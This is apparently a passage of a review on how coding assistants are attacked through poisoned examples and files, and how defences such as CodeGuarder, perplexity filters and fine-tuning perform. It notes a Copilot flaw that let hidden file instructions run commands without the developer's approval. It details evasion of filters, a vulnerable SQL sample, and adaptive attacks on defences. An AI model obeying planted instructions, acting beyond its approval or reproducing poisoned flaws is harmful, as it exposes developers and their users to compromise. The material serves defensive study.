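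Deployed products provide more evidence that assistants follow instructions hidden in the files they read. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot that let an instruction in a source file change the editor's settings to run commands without the developer's approval. Public vulnerability records also list related flaws in Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and Zed. These flaws can give an attacker control of the developer's computer, but they don't show that the assistants imitate bad examples.

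*MalSkillBench* (2026) cites a real campaign in which attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills, which were plugins disguised as legitimate ones, to a marketplace. The campaign shows that attackers already target places where agents find new material.

### How often it might happen

As with attacks through a knowledge base, a planted example can succeed only if it reaches the prompt and the model reproduces its flaw. The developer then has to accept the flawed code.

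The product tests mainly measure whether assistants copy planted material, because the researchers made sure the material was present. Lyu and colleagues therefore call their results conditional failure rates. The tests show that such attacks are feasible, but none of them measures how often attackers plant examples in real projects or how often those examples enter an assistant's context.

Of the 269 respondents to Lyu and colleagues' survey, only 28.6% always reviewed suggestions thoroughly, and 12.3% explicitly checked their security. Most (81.1%) had noticed insecure suggestions, but these could have come from the model's training rather than the context. A more specific sign of copying is that 62.4% had seen test data, such as keys, suggested for use in a live product. The respondents came from one large IT company and one university, and reported their own behaviour.

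### Looking for a real incident

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT to write a trading bot. Based on the trader's own account, heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the code sent the private key to his digital wallet to a fraudulent website. Thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes, and he lost $2,500.

An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the trader's screenshot showed a list of sources, so ChatGPT had apparently found the website through a web search. Some people had suspected that scammers poisoned its training data. A web search would make the case similar to an attack through retrieved examples, though it isn't clear whether ChatGPT copied sample code from the website. The scammers may also have written the page to deceive human programmers, not language models.

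None of these studies or news reports describes a confirmed case in which an assistant copied a flaw from a planted example into code that people went on to use. Such cases may have happened without anyone noticing, because they would be hard to trace. The assistants that Štorek and colleagues surveyed gave developers no log of the gathered context. The project's history would show who added the insecure line, but usually not which examples were in the prompt. The provider may also have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates, so repeating the request might not give the same result.

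A similar flaw found elsewhere in the project might not be the source of a flawed suggestion, since common mistakes appear in many places. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of online discussions about Copilot, notes that users can't verify where a suggestion comes from. Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* describes a case in which ChatGPT recommended a package that didn't exist. A closer look pointed to accidental data poisoning, though the model had first seemed to have invented the package.

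Intent would also be hard to prove, since programmers often make honest mistakes and rename variables. Investigators would have a better chance if the planted material contained something distinctive, such as a fake package name or the address of a fraudulent website. A missing security check would be harder to trace because it could have come from almost anywhere.

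## Tests of defences

A developer can defend against bad examples before they reach the prompt, while the model writes its code, or afterwards. In most of the experiments, the defence made attacks less successful but didn't stop them. CodeGuarder, which adds security advice to the prompt, cut the success rate of one attack by 20 to 40 percentage points, but 40% to 71% of attempts still worked.

### Filters for odd text and code

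A strange phrase planted as a trigger may stand out from the text around it. Some filters try to detect this with perplexity, the measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A filter called ONION tests each word by deleting it and recalculating the text's perplexity. If the text becomes much more predictable without a word, ONION removes that word as suspicious.

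DICE, the attack that renames variables in demonstrations, gives such a filter little to detect. In the bank-account program, `amount` is about as natural as `balance`. DICE also takes its new names from a language model's predictions, so they tend to be likely. Deleting a name can even make the code less predictable, since `= 0` is less likely than `amount = 0`. Ordinary code also contains odd names, so a filter strict enough to catch DICE might remove `STATEalias0`, which follows the naming style of one dataset's correct queries.

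Ge and colleagues tested ONION and another filter, STRIP, on altered demonstrations. STRIP mixes an input with other material several times and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes, because a trigger tends to force the same answer each time. These were DICE's success rates against StarChat on defect detection:

| Altered demonstrations | No filter | ONION | STRIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
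| One | 21.6% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Three | 40.1% | 33.9% | 35.5% |
| Five | 50.0% | 49.1% | 42.3% |

ONION nearly halved the attack's success rate with one demonstration but made almost no difference with five. With one demonstration, the attack may depend on only one or two altered names, so removing one can be enough to make it fail, whereas more of the altered names are likely to remain when there are five.

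The experiment covers one model and one task, and its success rates conflict with the accuracies reported in the same paper. Ge and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate, which matters because a filter that deleted every variable would stop DICE completely but also ruin the demonstrations.

*BadCodePrompt* also reports that state-of-the-art defences against prompt backdoors were ineffective overall against its attack. The code planted by the attack doesn't change what the program does, so a filter could easily misclassify it as part of the example author's coding style.

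### Controlling what enters the knowledge base

A company can restrict who may add examples to its knowledge base, or record where each entry came from so that it can remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. Štorek and colleagues consider such tracking promising for coding assistants, but they didn't test it. They also suggest processing code from different sources separately, but think this would first require a much better understanding of how language models work internally.

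A code collection can be insecure even if attackers are kept out. In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined CodeSearchNet, a widely used collection of open-source code, and found that 684 of the 841 pieces of Java code that called random-number functions (81%) used weak randomness. Weak randomness is harmless for shuffling a playlist, but it can make a password or login token easy to guess.

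A developer could also scan the collection for flaws, but planted entries are so rare that false alarms could far outnumber correct ones. In the earlier study by Lin, Chen and colleagues, the language model that judged the code flagged about 12% to 19% of secure functions as flawed. The knowledge base that Gadey and colleagues poisoned held 12,053 secure functions and 85 flawed ones. A scanner that caught all 85 and wrongly flagged 12% of the secure functions would raise about 1,530 alarms, of which only one in 18 would be correct.

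The scanner flagged many functions, but the developer could discard them all instead of checking them by hand, and would lose only about an eighth of the secure ones. This might be worthwhile for common tasks with hundreds of examples, but for an obscure library with three, it could remove the only useful one.

Re-ranking is a milder defence that moves suspicious examples down the list but keeps them in the collection. The re-ranker in Gadey and colleagues' experiments scored only how well an example fitted the request, and it let through all 85 flawed functions. A re-ranker that also scored security would make the same kinds of mistake as a scanner.

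Rewording the requests before retrieval didn't keep out any of Gadey and colleagues' planted functions either. It only lowered the average similarity between a request and its planted function from 0.77 to 0.72.

### Clean examples and general warnings

Secure examples may not be enough to counteract a flawed one in the same prompt. Half of the demonstrations in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' robot experiments were clean by default, and most prompts in Gadey and colleagues' tests probably contained two secure examples beside the planted one, but both attacks usually succeeded. Neither study varied the number of clean examples. Adding more might work better, but would make the prompt longer.

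A general warning also seems to be a weak defence. In Chen, Tworek and colleagues' experiment, the warning about bugs helped Codex only a little. Asking a model to avoid flaws can't help much with a particular flaw it doesn't recognise.

### How CodeGuarder chooses its advice

CodeGuarder, the defence by Lin, Wang and colleagues, gives the model specific advice. In one case, GPT-4o had to write a C function that puts a list of tasks into a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory. The retrieved example used `sprintf`, which doesn't check whether the text fits, and GPT-4o used it too. When the prompt also warned against `sprintf`, the model chose `snprintf`, which limits the length of the text.

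The system finds such advice in five steps:

1. Before any requests arrive, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) goes through the vulnerabilities and fixes in ReposVul. For each, it records what the code was for, what caused the flaw and how the developers fixed it, with code samples. This produces about 15,000 entries, because some vulnerabilities have several causes.
2. When a request arrives, the same model splits it into smaller tasks, such as "allocate memory" and "copy the string".
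3. For each small task, an embedding retriever finds the entries about code with the most similar purpose.
4. CodeGuarder estimates how risky each small task is and keeps the five riskiest.
5. It adds those tasks and their advice to the prompt, after the request and the usual code examples.

The risk score in the fourth step is a simple sum:

$$W_q = \sum_{s \in S_q} w_s$$

Here $S_q$ is the set of entries found for the small task $q$, and $w_s$ is the weight of entry $s$. The weight depends on how often language models produce the entry's type of flaw, according to an earlier study of 13 models. Null-pointer errors, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, have a weight of 0.40, buffer overflows have 0.26, and any type missing from the study's list has 0.01.

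The list consists mostly of memory and arithmetic errors, and SQL injection isn't on it. A small task with three entries about SQL injection therefore scores 0.03, while one with three entries about null pointers scores 1.2. This doesn't matter for short requests, because CodeGuarder keeps up to five small tasks. In a longer request, the advice about SQL would be among the first that CodeGuarder drops.

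### CodeGuarder's own results

Lin, Wang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on tasks from the benchmark CyberSecEval. A scanner with fixed rules checked the generated code. The table shows the average share of programs in C, C++, Java and Python in which it found no flaw:

| Code examples in the knowledge base | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder | Gain in points |
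| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure only | 60.8% | 73.1% | 12.2 |
| Five flawed ones planted for each request | 50.6% | 66.5% | 16.0 |
| Flawed ones planted without knowing the requests | 60.1% | 73.2% | 13.2 |

The paper gives these gains as 20%, 32% and 22%, relative to the rates without CodeGuarder.

In the last row, planting flawed examples had lowered the rate by less than one point, so the attack had done little harm for a defence to undo. The gain is about the same as with a secure knowledge base.

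The second row is a real test, but most of its 16-point gain also appears without poisoning. A better measure of protection is the drop in the rate caused by the planted examples, which was 10.3 points without CodeGuarder and 6.6 points with it. The defence therefore removed a little over a third of their effect. The defended system was still more secure under attack than the undefended one was with clean examples, which may matter most to a developer.

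CodeGuarder's security advice did not make the code less correct. On two sets of ordinary programming problems, all four models solved 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points more problems on the first attempt with the advice than without it.

However, the protection varied by programming language and type of flaw. With examples planted for each request, the scanner still flagged 47% of Java programs. CodeGuarder had no advice specific to Rust, and the share of secure Rust programs rose only from 38.7% to 40.7%. With DeepSeek-V3, CodeGuarder prevented an average of 89% of the memory errors in one broad class and 36% of SQL injections. It prevented only 8% of path traversals, in which a user can open files outside the intended folder, and one of 13 cases of cross-site scripting.

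About 96% of the scanner's alarms are correct, but this figure doesn't measure how many flaws the scanner misses. Advice such as "avoid `sprintf`" also steers the model away from the patterns a rule-based scanner looks for. Some programs may therefore have passed because they no longer contained a suspicious function, even though other flaws remained.

### CodeGuarder against purpose-built examples

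Gadey and colleagues gave CodeGuarder a harder test with CodePoisonRAG. The attack succeeded this often out of 85 attempts:

| Model | No defence | CodeGuarder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 68 (80%) | 34 (40%) |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 79 (93%) | 60 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 68 (80%) | 51 (60%) |

CodeGuarder halved the number of successful attacks on Qwen but cut it by only a quarter on the other two models. In the CodeLlama test, 84 of the 85 planted functions still reached the prompt, because CodeGuarder adds advice but doesn't remove any code.

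In the control test with secure functions, CodeLlama produced the chosen flaw in 25 of 85 cases, compared with 60 when it was under attack and defended by CodeGuarder. In this test, the defended system under attack was much less secure than the undefended system with clean examples, the reverse of what Lin, Wang and colleagues found. Functions written for the expected task may be harder to defend against. The two studies also used different requests, and Gadey and colleagues' judge checked only for the chosen flaw. Gadey and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes added superficial security checks but kept the vulnerable path.

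Across the three models, CodeGuarder reduced SQL injections from 23 to 12 out of 30. It did much less against code injection, in which a program runs an outsider's text as code. Successful attacks of that kind fell from 30 to 26 out of 30.

The choice of judge affects the totals more than it affects the size of the reduction. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged Qwen's programs, it found the flaw in all 85 without the defence and in 52 with it, a drop of 33 compared with 34 in the table.

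The defence improved security but raised the average number of tokens per request from 1,238 to 2,236 and the time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds, both increases of about 80%.

### Fine-tuning as a defence

A developer can also change the model itself. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure programs to make it more likely to generate secure ones. Lin, Wang and colleagues compared it with CodeGuarder on requests without retrieved code. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, 72.3% of SafeCoder's programs passed the scanner, compared with 79.4% of CodeGuarder's. Since the prompts contained no planted examples, this comparison doesn't show which method better resists them.

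Štorek and colleagues tried adversarial fine-tuning. They searched for renamed variables that fooled three small models, added the altered programs to the training data with the correct answers, and fine-tuned the models on the combined set. Then they ran the search again on the new models:

| Model | Success before | Success after | Average tries before | Average tries after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
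| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.8% | 87.4% | 177 | 444 |

Only CodeT5+ became harder to attack. The other two seem to have become easier to attack, though Štorek and colleagues say this may be random variation.

Adversarial fine-tuning has been reported to be ineffective against XOXO, but the three models tested were classifying C functions as vulnerable or not, rather than writing code. The attack renamed variables in the function being classified, not in accompanying examples. The models were only about 62% accurate before any attack, so many of their correct answers may have been easy to overturn. A large code generator could respond quite differently to adversarial fine-tuning.

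### Why functional tests miss security flaws

Whatever happened in the prompt, the developer can still check the finished code. The usual check is to see whether it works. Suppose a developer asks for a function that finds the state a city is in, and a planted example leads the model to write this:

```python
def find_state(db, city):
    query = "SELECT state FROM city WHERE name = '" + city + "'"
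    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The developer tries "Toledo" and gets Ohio, then tries an invented name and gets no result. Both answers are right, but the function puts whatever the user types straight into the SQL command. If the user enters Coeur d'Alene, a real city in Idaho, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read `Alene` as SQL. An honest user would get an error message, but an attacker could choose text that changes what the command does.

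The secure version uses a placeholder:

```python
def find_state(db, city):
    query = "SELECT state FROM city WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (city,)).fetchall()
```

The database now receives the name separately from the command and never reads it as SQL. If both Toledo and Coeur d'Alene are in the table, the two versions compare like this:

| Check | Joined text | Placeholder |
| --- | --- | --- |
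| "Toledo" returns Ohio | passes | passes |
| An invented city returns nothing | passes | passes |
| "Coeur d'Alene" returns Idaho | fails | passes |
| Scan for user input joined into SQL | raises an alarm | no alarm |

The last check is a form of static analysis, which examines a program without running it. It traces data from a source that outsiders control (`city`) to a sensitive operation (`execute`) and raises an alarm if nothing in between makes the data safe. It can also raise false alarms. If the program only called the first function with names from a fixed list, the joined text would be harmless, but a simple scanner would still flag it.

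Static analysis is weaker at detecting flaws caused by missing code. One function in Štorek and colleagues' tests had to accept web addresses within a given domain, such as `example.com`, and its subdomains. GPT-4.1's secure version checked that a subdomain ended in a dot followed by the domain. After the attack, GPT-4.1 left out the dot, so the function also accepted any unrelated site whose name ended in the same letters. The code contains no dangerous operation for a scanner to detect, and a human reviewer has to notice one missing character.

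Attackers can hide a flaw from scanners, as Yan and colleagues did with CodeBreaker. Copilot's filter for vulnerable code didn't stop a SQL injection in Štorek and colleagues' demonstration.

Even ordinary bugs can get through a small set of tests. For 49% of the problems in HumanEval+ and 23% of those in MBPP+, at least one of the attacked models wrote a faulty program that passed more than 90% of the tests. If a bug shows up in fewer than 10% of possible tests, five tests chosen at random will catch it less than 41% of the time. A developer who tests unusual inputs, like the apostrophe above, should do better.

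### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests use attacks designed without the defence in mind. A real attacker may know which defence a company uses, particularly if it is published, and can change the attack to get around it.

Ge and colleagues did not design DICE to avoid filters. An attacker who expected the ONION filter could run it on each possible name and keep only those that passed. The low success rates with a single altered demonstration might then rise again.

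Gadey and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about CodeGuarder either, so the measured success rates probably understate what an informed attacker could do. Such an attacker could choose a type of flaw that the advice rarely prevents, or try to plant misleading entries in the security knowledge base, which comes from public records of vulnerabilities. Lin, Wang and colleagues poisoned only the code examples, so they didn't test how well CodeGuarder works when its advice is bad.

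The fine-tuning experiment by Štorek and colleagues was stricter in this respect, because the search ran against the fine-tuned models themselves. This may partly explain why fine-tuning looks less effective than the adversarial training that Huang and colleagues tried on older parsers. Huang and colleagues used test questions produced by fixed operations and did not search for new wordings that would fool the retrained parsers.

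Attackers can gain a lot by adapting, as Chen, Sun and colleagues showed with ARIA, their attack on customised coding assistants. Revising the attack's hidden instructions in response to an automated reviewer's feedback made them much harder to detect, with little or no drop in the attack's success rate.
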